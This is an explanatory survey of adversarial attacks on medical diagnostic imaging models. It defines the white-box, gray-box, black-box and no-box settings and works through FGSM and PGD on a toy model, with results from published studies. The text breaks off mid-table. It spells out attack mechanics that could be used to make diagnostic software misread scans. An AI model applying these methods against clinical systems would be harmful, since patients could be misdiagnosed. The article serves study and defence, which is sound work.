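# White-box, gray-box, black-box and no-box attacks on diagnostic imaging models

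## What is an adversarial attack on a diagnostic imaging model?

An adversarial attack on a diagnostic imaging model is a deliberate change to a medical image that causes the model to give a wrong result. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. For example, a model that correctly detected a collapsed lung in a chest X-ray may classify the altered X-ray as normal, while a radiologist sees the same lung in both versions. The attack does not change the model. How much an attacker can achieve depends on how much they can learn about the model, so researchers group attacks by that knowledge into white-box, gray-box, black-box and no-box settings.

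### What the model takes in and puts out

Computer-aided diagnosis software reads medical images for a clinician or alongside one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates computer-assisted detection, which draws a reader's eye to suspicious parts of an image, from computer-assisted diagnosis, according to Health Imaging's *FDA publishes final versions of 510(k) and premarket approval guidelines for CAD*. Diagnostic software helps characterize what is there, for instance whether a lesion looks cancerous. Most devices the agency has authorized in this area support a clinician's decision and do not make the primary diagnosis, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered all AI medical devices with FDA clearance or approval up to 5 December 2025, and radiology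 accounts for 78% of the total, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

The input to a diagnostic imaging model is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel (three per pixel for a colour photograph). Developers often rescale these values so that 0 is black and 1 is white. The output is typically a probability for each finding, and a finding counts as present if its probability is above a set threshold.

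For *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three typical diagnostic image classifiers. The first gives the probability of diabetic retinopathy severe enough for referral (grade 2 or worse) from a photograph of the retina. The second gives the probability of pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, from a chest X-ray. The third gives the probability of melanoma from a magnified photograph of the skin. The team started all three from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained them further on public medical images.

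Moving the threshold changes how many cases such a model gets right, so researchers often evaluate it with a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of diseased cases that the model detects against the share of healthy cases that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under that curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four diseased-healthy pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. An attack that lowers the 0.9 to 0.65 puts another pair in the wrong order and cuts the AUC to 0.5, which is what guessing would give. Attacks can reduce the AUC further, to 0 if every healthy image scores higher than every diseased one.

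### Weights, loss and gradient in a three-pixel model

ResNet-50 has some 25 million weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets and that determine how the pixels combine into a score. A model with three pixels and three weights is enough to show the mechanics. It is a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier that outputs a probability. Its image, on the 0–1 scale, is

x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3)

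and its weights are w = (2, -3, 4), with a constant, the bias, of -0.8. To get the score, multiply each pixel by its weight, add the results, and add the bias:

score = 2(0.5) - 3(0.4) + 4(0.3) - 0.8 = 0.2

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(-score)), turns this score into a 0.55 probability of disease. The model labels any image with a probability above 0.5 (a score above zero) "diseased", so it labels this one "diseased". Suppose the patient really is ill. The model is then correct, but by a small margin.

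The loss measures how wrong the model is on an image whose true label is known. For a diseased patient, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of disease, here -ln(0.55), or about 0.60. A confident correct answer would give a loss close to zero. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss on a large set of labelled images.

To find that direction, the training program computes a gradient: a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change, giving how fast the loss rises as that quantity goes up. In training the quantities are the weights. An attacker cannot change the weights but can change the image, so the useful slopes are those for the pixels. In the three-pixel model, with a diseased patient, they equal the predicted probability minus one, times the weights:

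(0.55 - 1) × (2, -3, 4) = (-0.90, 1.35, -1.80)

Brightening the second pixel, or darkening the first or third, therefore increases the model's loss. The third pixel has the steepest slope. Raising the second pixel from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.17 and raises the loss from 0.598 to 0.612, close to the increase of 0.0135 that the slope predicts. A deep network has no formula this short, but anyone with its weights can compute the slope for each pixel using the same routine that computes its training gradients.

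### The definition of an adversarial example

Write x for the original image, y for its true label, f for the model and δ for the change. An adversarial example is an image

x' = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and f(x') ≠ y

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any single pixel. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition for any measure of distance between two images, but mainly uses the largest single-pixel change, called the ℓ∞ norm. In its formulation, the attacker searches for the change within the budget that produces the highest loss.

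A budget should be stated with its pixel scale. The three-pixel model has ε = 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, so its first pixel can take any value from 0.47 to 0.53. On the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file, the same budget is 7.65 brightness steps. A change of only 0.03 on that scale would be lost when the pixel values were rounded to whole numbers for the file.

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label first, then looked for the smallest change to the image that produced it, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. On handwritten digits, changes with an average size of 0.058 made one small network misclassify every image, yet random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. An attack is a search for a rare direction of change that makes the model fail, and ordinary testing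 with grainy or noisy images can easily miss it.

Researchers still disagree about why such directions exist. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed them to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and tiny changes that all push the score the same way can add up to a large one, while random changes mostly cancel. Dong and colleagues also describe a later explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, that models learn patterns that predict the label in the training data but are fragile, and attacks exploit those patterns. The two explanations seem compatible to me, since small changes could accumulate through the fragile patterns that the model has learned to add up.

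The perturbation budget is meant to keep the attack hidden and to leave the true diagnosis unchanged, because a changed output is only an error if the patient's condition still shows in the image. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) distinguish adversarial attacks, which preserve what the image shows, from manipulations that add or remove a tumour. A model that reports an added tumour is correct about the image it was given. The researchers also consider such manipulations harder to carry out, because the change has to look real.

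How much an attacker can achieve within the budget has to be measured experimentally. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer* tested a network used in place of a human reader when engineers tune CT scan settings.

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a simple gradient attack on the classifier succeeded up to about 75% of the time with imperceptible changes to the scans. Much larger changes visibly corrupted them.

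Success rates also depend on whether an attack counts only if the model was correct on the original image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ on this requirement. Without it, the model's ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks.

### Which error, and at what stage

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), these conditions are C(x') ≠ y and C(x') = y*, respectively, where C is the classifier and y* is the chosen class.

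The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks matters for a model that grades retinopathy. An untargeted attack succeeds if it moves a patient from grade 2 to grade 3, but the patient still gets a referral. A targeted attack can aim for grade 0, which means no referral. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a radiology paper, calls targeted attacks "directional" and counts them among the most critical. With only two classes, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong answer, which is "healthy" in the three-pixel model. Even so, a missed cancer and a false alarm have very different consequences, and a pooled error rate doesn't show which one the attack produced.

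All of these attacks happen after training, when the model is in use, and security researchers call them evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model during training, so that the finished model has the fault built in. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes a hybrid called the backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds it to an image to trigger the error. Poisoning requires a way to alter the developer's data or code. From here on, "attack" means evasion only.

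### Threat models

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The goal is the error the attacker wants the model to make. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates capability, which is what the attacker can alter, from knowledge, which is what the attacker can see. For the three-pixel model, the goal is to turn "diseased" into "healthy", and the capability is to change each pixel by at most 0.03. The four access settings differ only in the attacker's knowledge, which can range from the full list of weights to nothing.

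The categories of a threat model overlap a little in practice. Vassilev and colleagues class the ability to send images to a model and read its outputs as a capability, whereas Carlini and colleagues discuss it under knowledge. The choice doesn't affect the attack, as long as the threat model includes this ability somewhere.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim needs a threat model to be falsifiable. Without one, "this model is robust" is either trivially false, since anyone who may replace the whole image can change the model's output, or impossible to refute, since its defender can dismiss each successful attack as unfair. A falsifiable claim would be that no attacker who has the weights and changes pixels by at most 0.03 on the 0–1 scale can flip the model's reading of more than 5% of the X-rays it reads correctly. One attack that exceeded 5% within those limits would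 disprove it.

Proving that a model is robust is much harder than showing that it isn't. Robustness depends on the worst change within the perturbation budget, which researchers usually can't compute exactly for a realistic network. Instead, they run the strongest attacks they have and report the results, so a failed attack may only mean that they haven't found a better one.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* cites a case in which accuracy on brain tumours fell from 87% to below 12%. To judge its own exposure, a hospital would also need to know the attack's budget and the attacker's access. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, success rates are not directly comparable across threat models, so the hospital cannot use them to rank this attack against one with a different goal or different access.

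Carlini and colleagues argue that pixel budgets, which limit how much an attack can change an image's pixels, match real threats poorly but are useful as a minimum test. In their view, a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, while passing proves much less. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) supports the point about passing. It tested attack images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as well as from the usual pixel-level methods. Training the classifier on attacked images did not restore its performance to the level it had on clean ones, and the generated images were the hardest to defend against.

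## How do the four settings differ in knowledge and queries?

An attacker needs a diagnostic model's weights to compute its gradients, but only a way to submit images to get its outputs. Dong and colleagues sort attacks on medical images into four settings by whether, and when, the attacker has the gradients and the outputs. The settings appear below in order of decreasing access.

| Setting | Gradients while preparing the attack | Gradients while making each image | Outputs seen | Number of queries |
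|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlimited |
| Gray-box (semi-white-box) | Yes | No | Only while preparing | Unlimited while preparing, then none |
| Black-box | No | No | Yes, usually probabilities | Limited |
| No-box (restricted black-box) | No | No | No | None |

Preparation is whatever the attacker does before working on a particular patient's image. A query is one image that the attacker submits to the target model (the model under attack) and sees the output for before sending the final attack image. The final image doesn't count as a query. A no-box attacker submits only that image and learns nothing from the model in time to use it.

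In the three-pixel model, a white-box attacker has the weights and can use them to compute the slope for every pixel. A gray-box attacker had the weights for a while and used them to train a generator, a program that turns any image into an altered one. When the patient's image arrives, the attacker uses only the generator. A black-box attacker never sees the weights but can submit images and read the model's output. The original image gives a probability of 0.550, and raising the second pixel from 0.40 to 0.41 gives 0.542, so brightening that pixel lowers the predicted probability of disease. A no-box attacker can't see the weights or query the model, so the attacker usually attacks a surrogate, a model that the attacker does hold, and hopes for transferability, meaning that the same altered image also fools the target.

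Research on medical images has concentrated heavily on white-box attacks. Of the nearly 60 works that Dong and colleagues tabulate, more than 40 have the white-box label, alone or with another. The no-box label appears on 17, black-box on six and gray-box on three. Dong and colleagues consider black-box and no-box attacks closer to real conditions in computer-aided diagnosis.

### Two meanings of "gray-box"

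The setting in the gray-box row goes back to *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), where Xiao, Li and colleagues called it "semi-whitebox". Their method, AdvGAN, trains a generator against the target model and a second network, which is trained to distinguish altered images from real ones. Once trained, the generator needs only the image to be altered, whereas earlier white-box methods needed the target's weights for every new image. Later work on such generators, including *GE-AdvGAN* (2024), kept the term, and Dong and colleagues treat it as a synonym for gray-box.

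The restriction in this setting is a little artificial, because anyone who had the weights long enough to train a generator could often have kept a copy and used it for white-box attacks. The setting therefore describes what the attack needs when it is used. It fits an attacker whose access was temporary, or one who wants to alter many images quickly.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors when added to many different images. An attacker can compute it with the target's gradients and then add it to new images without using the model again, which makes it gray-box by the table's columns. However, Dong and colleagues discuss universal perturbations as white-box attacks and reserve "gray-box" for generators, and the rest of this account does the same.

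The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues recognizes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query the model. A gray-box attacker is in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights, have the weights but not the training data, or hold data with the same distribution as the training data.

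An attacker who learns from a product brochure that a hospital's X-ray software runs on ResNet-50, but can't get the weights, is a gray-box attacker under the NIST definitions. Dong and colleagues don't classify attackers by their knowledge of the architecture, so in their scheme the same person is a black-box attacker if they can query the software and a no-box attacker if they can't. Their scheme also has a separate class, which the NIST taxonomy lacks, for an attacker who trains a generator with full access and then works without it.

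One NIST example of a gray-box attacker has the model's weights but not its training data. This classification is awkward because such an attacker can compute every gradient that a white-box attack needs. The taxonomy's own chapter on evasion attacks describes white-box as full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. That definition, which doesn't require the training data, is the useful one for image attacks. From here on, white-box means that the attacker has the architecture and weights, with or without the training data, and this report specifies whether it is using gray-box in the generator sense or the partial-knowledge sense.

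### Where "no-box" came from, and how it became stricter

Chen, Zhang and colleagues seem to have introduced the term "no-box" to this literature in *ZOO* (2017), a paper about attacking image classifiers through their outputs. They complained that researchers used "black-box" inconsistently, sometimes for the hardest case, in which the attacker has ordinary images and their labels but knows nothing about the target and may not query it. They named that case "no-box" and kept "black-box" for attackers who can submit images and read the results. Their diagram of the field used two kinds of access, to gradients and to queries. Dong and colleagues built on this diagram by adding when the attacker has the gradients, which separates white-box from gray-box.

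Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, credit the term to that 2017 paper but define it more strictly. Their attacker can't query the model and has neither its training set nor any model already trained on that set. The attacker has only a handful of images of the same kind, at most 20 in most of their experiments.

Taking away the training data matters a great deal, because attacks without queries usually depend on a good surrogate. Li and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs with a perturbation budget of 0.08 on the 0–1 scale. Eight target models were right on 88% of the unaltered images, on average. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary classifier trained with 20 images or fewer only brought that down to 82%. A surrogate trained on a large dataset, possibly the targets' own, brought it down to 39%. Neither attacker sent a query, so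 Dong and colleagues' scheme would call both no-box. (Li and colleagues then designed a different kind of surrogate for tiny datasets, which reached 43%.)

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, formally defined the stricter version as a setting where the attacker has neither the target's training data nor its outputs, only some samples that the target probably classifies correctly. They also attribute this to Chen and colleagues, but the 2017 passage only partly supports the attribution. It rules out queries and calls the target "completely unknown" but never mentions the target's training data. It describes attacks that transfer from a "self-trained" network but doesn't say what that network was trained on.

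Sun and colleagues also require that the attacker have only a few samples. An attacker with as many images as the developer could train an equivalent model, and withholding the original training set would then offer no protection. This could easily happen in medical imaging, because developers and attackers may both use the same public X-ray archives.

In a no-box attack, the attacker can neither query the target model nor see its weights. In a strict no-box attack, the attacker also lacks the target's training data and any model trained on comparable data, and has only a few images of the same kind. Most of the confusion about whether no-box attacks are "realistic" comes from conflating these two settings, since an attacker with a public chest X-ray archive is in a much better position than one with 20 scans.

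### The same attack under several names

Many researchers don't use the term "no-box" and call every attack without access to the weights black-box. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) distinguishes black-box attacks "with probes", its word for queries, from a "complete black box scenario" without them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses the term "transfer-based black-box" for a setting in which attackers send the target no queries while generating their images.

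In a 2021 medical imaging study, Bortsova and colleagues call their attacks black-box, although they created them using surrogate models. Dong and colleagues list what appears to be the same study as no-box, since the year, image types and attack methods match. A reader who saw only the label "black-box" might think the results show what an attacker can do by querying a diagnostic model, but they concern attackers who never query it.

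Under the NIST taxonomy, an attacker who trains a surrogate model on data distributed like the target's training data fits both the black-box and gray-box descriptions. The taxonomy lists transfer from another model among black-box methods, but it also names access to such data as a typical gray-box assumption. The attacker in *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) is just as hard to classify. It sends no queries, but has a target dataset and knows the family of models that the target belongs to. This would be no-box under Dong and colleagues' scheme, while the NIST definitions suggest gray-box.

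| What the attacker has | Name used here | NIST class | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights throughout | White-box | White-box, or gray-box if the training data is missing | Open-box |
| Full access while training a generator, none afterwards | Gray-box, generator sense | No separate class | Semi-white-box |
| Part of the design, such as the architecture, but not all of it | Gray-box, partial-knowledge sense | Gray-box | None in common use |
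| Outputs only | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box with probes |
| No queries, but a surrogate trained on the same or similar data | No-box | Black-box or gray-box | Transfer-based black-box, restricted black-box |
| No queries and only a few images | Strict no-box | Black-box | Lightweight black-box |

### Finer distinctions among attackers without the weights

Attackers in the same setting can also differ greatly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and groups them by what each assumes. It uses "black-box" for all attackers who lack the model's internals, so its taxonomy subdivides both the black-box and the no-box rows above. The taxonomy has four axes, plus the availability of pretrained models.

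The first axis is whether the attacker can make interactive queries. Suya and colleagues count only queries sent before the final attack. Their example of an attacker without them is someone who writes malware for a victim's computer but can't test it on the victim's malware detector. At the other extreme, an attacker runs an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware and can send unlimited queries, though the weights stay hidden. Between the two, a service may cap queries or charge for them, or the attacker may send fewer to avoid suspicion.

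The second axis is how much detail the model returns. A hard-label model returns only the predicted class, a top-k model returns scores for the k most likely classes, and a full-score model returns a score for every class. In the three-pixel example, the black-box attacker learned something because the probability fell from 0.550 to 0.542. With hard labels, both queries would have returned "diseased" and the attacker would have learned much less.

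In the middle category, where an attacker sees only the highest scores, how much a diagnostic model reveals depends on the task. If the model chooses between "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", the top score reveals both probabilities because they add up to 1. If it scores a dozen chest findings separately, showing only the three highest scores hides the other nine. Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed explicitly for top-k scores, although they consider this the most likely setting for attacks on deployed classifiers.

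The remaining two axes describe the data the attacker has before the attack begins. One is quality, which is whether that data overlaps with the target's training data not at all, partly or completely. Overlap depends on the kinds of images and labels, so complete overlap doesn't require identical files. If the target grades diabetic retinopathy, everyday photographs have no overlap, retinal photographs labelled for a different eye disease overlap partly, and graded photographs from the same screening programme overlap completely.

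Data quantity has two levels, depending on whether there is enough to train a useful model. Suya and colleagues don't fix the threshold, but they suggest treating the data as sufficient if a surrogate trained on it comes within a chosen margin of the target's accuracy. Experiments by Sun and colleagues count against that test because they suggest that a surrogate can be good enough for attacks even if it is useless as a classifier. One of their surrogates, trained on 1,000 images, classified only 2.36% of test images correctly, compared with 63.24% for one trained on 1.2 million. Attacks on the early layers of such weak surrogates still transferred to the target models.

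Pretrained models make it harder to classify an attacker's data. Someone who downloads a chest X-ray classifier may have no X-rays, yet still benefits from all the images its developers used. Suya and colleagues record such an attacker as having no data of their own, and rate quality by the data used to train the downloaded model. If its developers trained it on the same public archive as the target, the two models' training data overlap completely.

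The survey sorts attacks by the quality of the attacker's data (three levels), its quantity (two levels) and the kind of access (no queries, hard labels, top-k scores or full scores), which gives 24 combinations. It has no attacks in 12 of them. Eight of those 12 involve attackers with plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice. Their example is an attacker who uses ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, against a medical image classifier. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the survey classifies an attacker who downloads a model trained on ImageNet as having "no data".

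The taxonomy has no axis for knowledge of the architecture, so it can't represent the partial knowledge that puts an attacker in NIST's gray-box class. It also has no axis for the number of queries, so an attack that needs 50 queries can have the same position as one that needs 50,000. A description of a study therefore also needs to state what the attacker knows about the architecture and how many queries the attack uses.

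### Placing a study in a setting

Researchers usually attack models that they trained themselves, so they have the weights whatever setting they are studying. The way to classify an attack is therefore by what the method uses. These questions, taken in order, are enough for most studies:

1. Does the method use the target's weights or gradients for each image it alters? If so, it is white-box.
2. Does it use them only beforehand, to train a generator? That is gray-box in the generator sense.
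3. Does the attacker see the target's output for any image before sending the final attack? Then it is black-box, and the number of queries and the detail of the output belong in the description.
4. If the answer to all three is no, the attack is no-box. Is the attacker also without the target's training data and any model trained on comparable data, with only a few images to work from? In that case it is strict no-box.
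5. Whatever the answer so far, does an attacker without the weights know part of the design, such as the architecture? If so, "partial knowledge" should be added to the label.

Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, applied the one-pixel attack to chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans, mainly with ResNet-50 as the target. The attack changes only one pixel but can give it any value. Trying every position and colour in a 224-by-224 colour image would take about 842 billion attempts. Tsai and colleagues instead used differential evolution, a search method that starts with 100 random candidates, combines them into 100 new ones, and keeps the better of each old and new pair. The program compares candidates by submitting the altered images to the model and checking its confidence scores. It repeats this for up to 100 rounds.

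The search never needs the model's weights or gradients, so the answers to the first two questions are no. The answer to the third is yes, which makes the attack black-box. If the program stores the scores of the candidates it keeps, it needs at most about 10,000 queries per image. On the axes of Suya and colleagues, the attacker has interactive queries and detailed confidence scores, and needs no extra data. For X-rays with several possible findings, the search compares the whole set of scores with the image's labels, so top-k scores would not be enough unless the method were changed.

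Dong and colleagues' table nevertheless has a white-box entry that matches this paper in year, method and image types, and their text also classifies one-pixel attacks found by evolutionary search as white-box. Yet in the same passage they recommend evolutionary search for problems in which the function is unknown or too complex to model directly, and a black-box attacker faces such a problem. The white-box label probably describes the experiment, in which the researchers had the model, rather than what the attack requires. The researchers' unlimited queries are a less likely explanation, because Dong and colleagues classify other attacks that query the target many times as black-box. Tsai and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining white-box and black-box attacks and then introducing the one-pixel attack under its own heading.

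The survey classifies AmdGAN, a 2022 attack by Wang and colleagues, as black-box, although its use of a generator suggests gray-box. According to Dong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues first queried the target many times, trained a second model to imitate its outputs, and used gradients from that copy to train the generator. The answer is therefore no to the first two questions and yes to the third, which makes AmdGAN black-box. The attacker sends all the queries during preparation and can then alter any number of new images without sending another. Xiao and colleagues ran AdvGAN both with the real target and with a copy trained on its outputs, so a method's name isn't enough to tell which setting a study belongs to.

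## Why do white-box attacks need the model itself?

A white-box attack uses the target model's pixel gradient to decide how to change the image, and computing that gradient exactly requires the model's weights. In the three-pixel model, the slopes have the same signs for every diseased patient, so the attacker needs to read the weights only once. In a deep network, the slopes differ between images and change as the attacker alters a single image, so the attacker has to keep using the model to recompute them.

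### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as a straight line close to the original image. Write gᵢ for the slope at pixel i. A change δ then raises the loss by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel has its own term and its own limit, |δᵢ| ≤ ε, so the attacker can maximize the terms one at a time. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is to raise the pixel by the full ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is to lower it by ε. Together these choices give

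x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the list of pixel slopes and "sign" turns each slope into +1 or -1. A steep slope doesn't earn its pixel a bigger change, because the budget has the same cap for every pixel and the attacker gains nothing by using less than all of it.

In the three-pixel model the slopes for the diseased patient were -0.90, 1.35 and -1.80. With ε = 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second:

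x' = (0.47, 0.43, 0.27)

score = 2(0.47) - 3(0.43) + 4(0.27) - 0.8 = -0.07

Each pixel has moved against the sign of its weight, so the score falls by 0.03 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 0.27, from 0.20 to -0.07. The probability of disease drops from 0.55 to 0.48, and the model now labels a sick patient "healthy".

An attacker without the weights could still guess which way to move each pixel. Moving each of three pixels up or down by 0.03 gives eight combinations, but only one changes the model's classification. The next best lowers the score by 0.15, which leaves it above zero.

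For logistic regression, the straight-line assumption holds exactly for the score, so no other change within the budget moves the score further toward the wrong class. The smallest budget that can flip the prediction for this image is therefore 0.20/9, or about 0.022. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits.

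### What the attacker uses from the model

For a deep network, the attacker gets the slopes in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network to get a score and a loss. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers to the pixels, multiplying slopes as it goes. Both passes use the weights, and the backward pass also uses the intermediate values from the forward pass.

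| Part | Use in the attack | Effect of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Turns the image file into the numbers that enter the network | The change can end up misplaced, too small or lost in rounding |
| Architecture | Gives the order of operations for both passes | The attacker can't compute the target's slopes |
| Weights | Set the score in the forward pass and the slopes in the backward pass | The slopes belong to a different model |
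| Loss and label | Define which direction counts as worse | The attack can push towards the wrong outcome |

The training loss is the easiest of these to replace. In the three-pixel model, any loss that rises as the score falls gives slopes with the same signs. The Carlini-Wagner attack, another common white-box method, replaces the training loss with the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. The training images aren't in the table because neither pass uses them.

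The effect of preprocessing on an attack is easy to overlook. Goodfellow and colleagues chose a budget of 0.007 for one attack on a photograph classifier because that was the size of one 8-bit brightness step after the network's conversion. For a network that takes inputs from -1 to 1, one brightness step is 2/255. A budget of 1/255 on that scale is only half a step, so saving the image as an 8-bit file could erase the attack. Many experiments avoid this problem by feeding the altered values directly to the network, as Bortsova and colleagues assume in their threat model. An attacker who can only edit the stored file needs a change that also survives cropping, resizing and rounding.

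The weights are the hardest part of the model to do without. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient one pixel at a time, but each gradient for a 224-by-224 greyscale image would take about 50,000 queries. An attacker with the weights can compute the whole gradient with one forward and one backward pass on their own computer, and send the hospital's system only the final image.

### How small changes add up in a full-size image

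In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε × m × n. The three-pixel model has m = 3 and n = 3, which gives 0.27 again.

Now take a linear model for a 224-by-224 greyscale image, with 50,176 weights of average size 0.01. (The weights are invented for the example.) Suppose the budget is 1/255 on the 0–1 scale, one brightness step in an ordinary file. The score can fall by

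(1/255) × 0.01 × 50,176 ≈ 1.97

which is enough to take a probability of disease from 0.87 to below 0.5. No single pixel matters much here, since each contributes about 0.00004.

If each pixel instead moves one step up or down at random, the typical change in the score is about 0.009, assuming weights of equal size. This is smaller by a factor of 224, the square root of the number of pixels. The two cases differ only in the signs of the 50,176 pixel changes, which the attacker gets from the gradient.

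In a deep network, the slopes at the given image take the place of the weights. The sum is then only an estimate, because the slopes can change before the pixels have moved by the full ε.

### Projected gradient descent

Adding one component, of a kind common in deep networks, to the three-pixel model makes FGSM fail. The component adds nothing to the score while the second pixel is at or below 0.415, and above that it adds 20 times the excess. The second pixel is 0.40 in the original image, so the score and slopes there are the same as before, and FGSM makes the same move. That move raises the second pixel to 0.43, where the component adds 20 × 0.015 = 0.30. The score ends at 0.23, higher than it started.

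Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, Π returns it to that limit. With α = 0.01, the first step gives (0.49, 0.41, 0.29) and a score of 0.11. The second gives (0.48, 0.42, 0.28), where the extra component has started to contribute and the score is 0.12. The slope for the second pixel has now changed sign, so the third step lowers that pixel while the other two continue as before. The image is then (0.47, 0.41, 0.27), the score is -0.01, and the model labels it "healthy". A fourth step would raise the second pixel again and increase the score to 0.06, so it is worth keeping the best image found so far.

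The attack needed to use the model three times for one patient. A copy of the gradient at the original image would not have been enough, because the sign that mattered most could not be determined from it.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget; without the random start, it is called the basic iterative method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used random starts to check whether PGD gets stuck on poor solutions. They ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The final images differed, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that an isolated image with a much higher loss could exist where such methods rarely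 find it. Even so, PGD became a standard test of how well a model resists a well-informed attacker.

### Early experiments on medical images

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, were among the first to use these methods on medical images. They trained three networks to sort skin photographs into ten diagnoses, using half of a library of 1,300 images, and three more to outline structures in brain MRI scans, using 27 scans. To attack a network that does this outlining, or segmentation, which gives every pixel a label, the attacker picks a wrong label, adds up the gap between its score and the correct label's score over many pixels, and follows the gradient that narrows the gap.

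Segmentation results use the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one (1 is perfect). The "attacked" column averages several attack methods.

| Model | Task | Clean | Random noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | Skin, accuracy | 71% | 69% | 64% |
| Inception V4 | Skin, accuracy | 81% | 76% | 63% |
| MobileNet | Skin, accuracy | 80% | 65% | 56% |
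| SegNet | Brain, Dice | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | Brain, Dice | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| DenseNet | Brain, Dice | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

U-Net and DenseNet were equally good on clean scans and far apart under attack, which ordinary testing would not have revealed.

Paschali and colleagues computed the altered images on separately trained models, so in the terms used here these are no-box results, not white-box ones. The results also varied widely by method, which the averages don't show. FGSM images made on another MobileNet cut MobileNet's accuracy to 21%, and those made on the two Inception networks cut it to 28% and 34%. DeepFool and the saliency map attack, which aim for very small or very selective changes, left it between 66% and 74%. They may have done so poorly because a change that only just crosses one model's boundary can easily fail to cross another's.

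Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, did give the attacker the target's own gradients. (They also cite Paschali and colleagues for a fall in accuracy from above 87% to almost 0%, which doesn't match the figures in that paper.) They trained ResNet-50 on the same retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma tasks as Finlayson and colleagues. Their attacks were untargeted, and PGD took 20 steps per image. With a budget of 1/255, on inputs that they had scaled to run from -1 to 1, the results were:

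| | Retina: accuracy | AUC | Chest X-ray: accuracy | AUC | Skin: accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 0.82 | 94.0% | 0.61 | 87.6% | 0.79 |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 0.04 | 1.9% | 0.01 | 30.0% | 0.21 |
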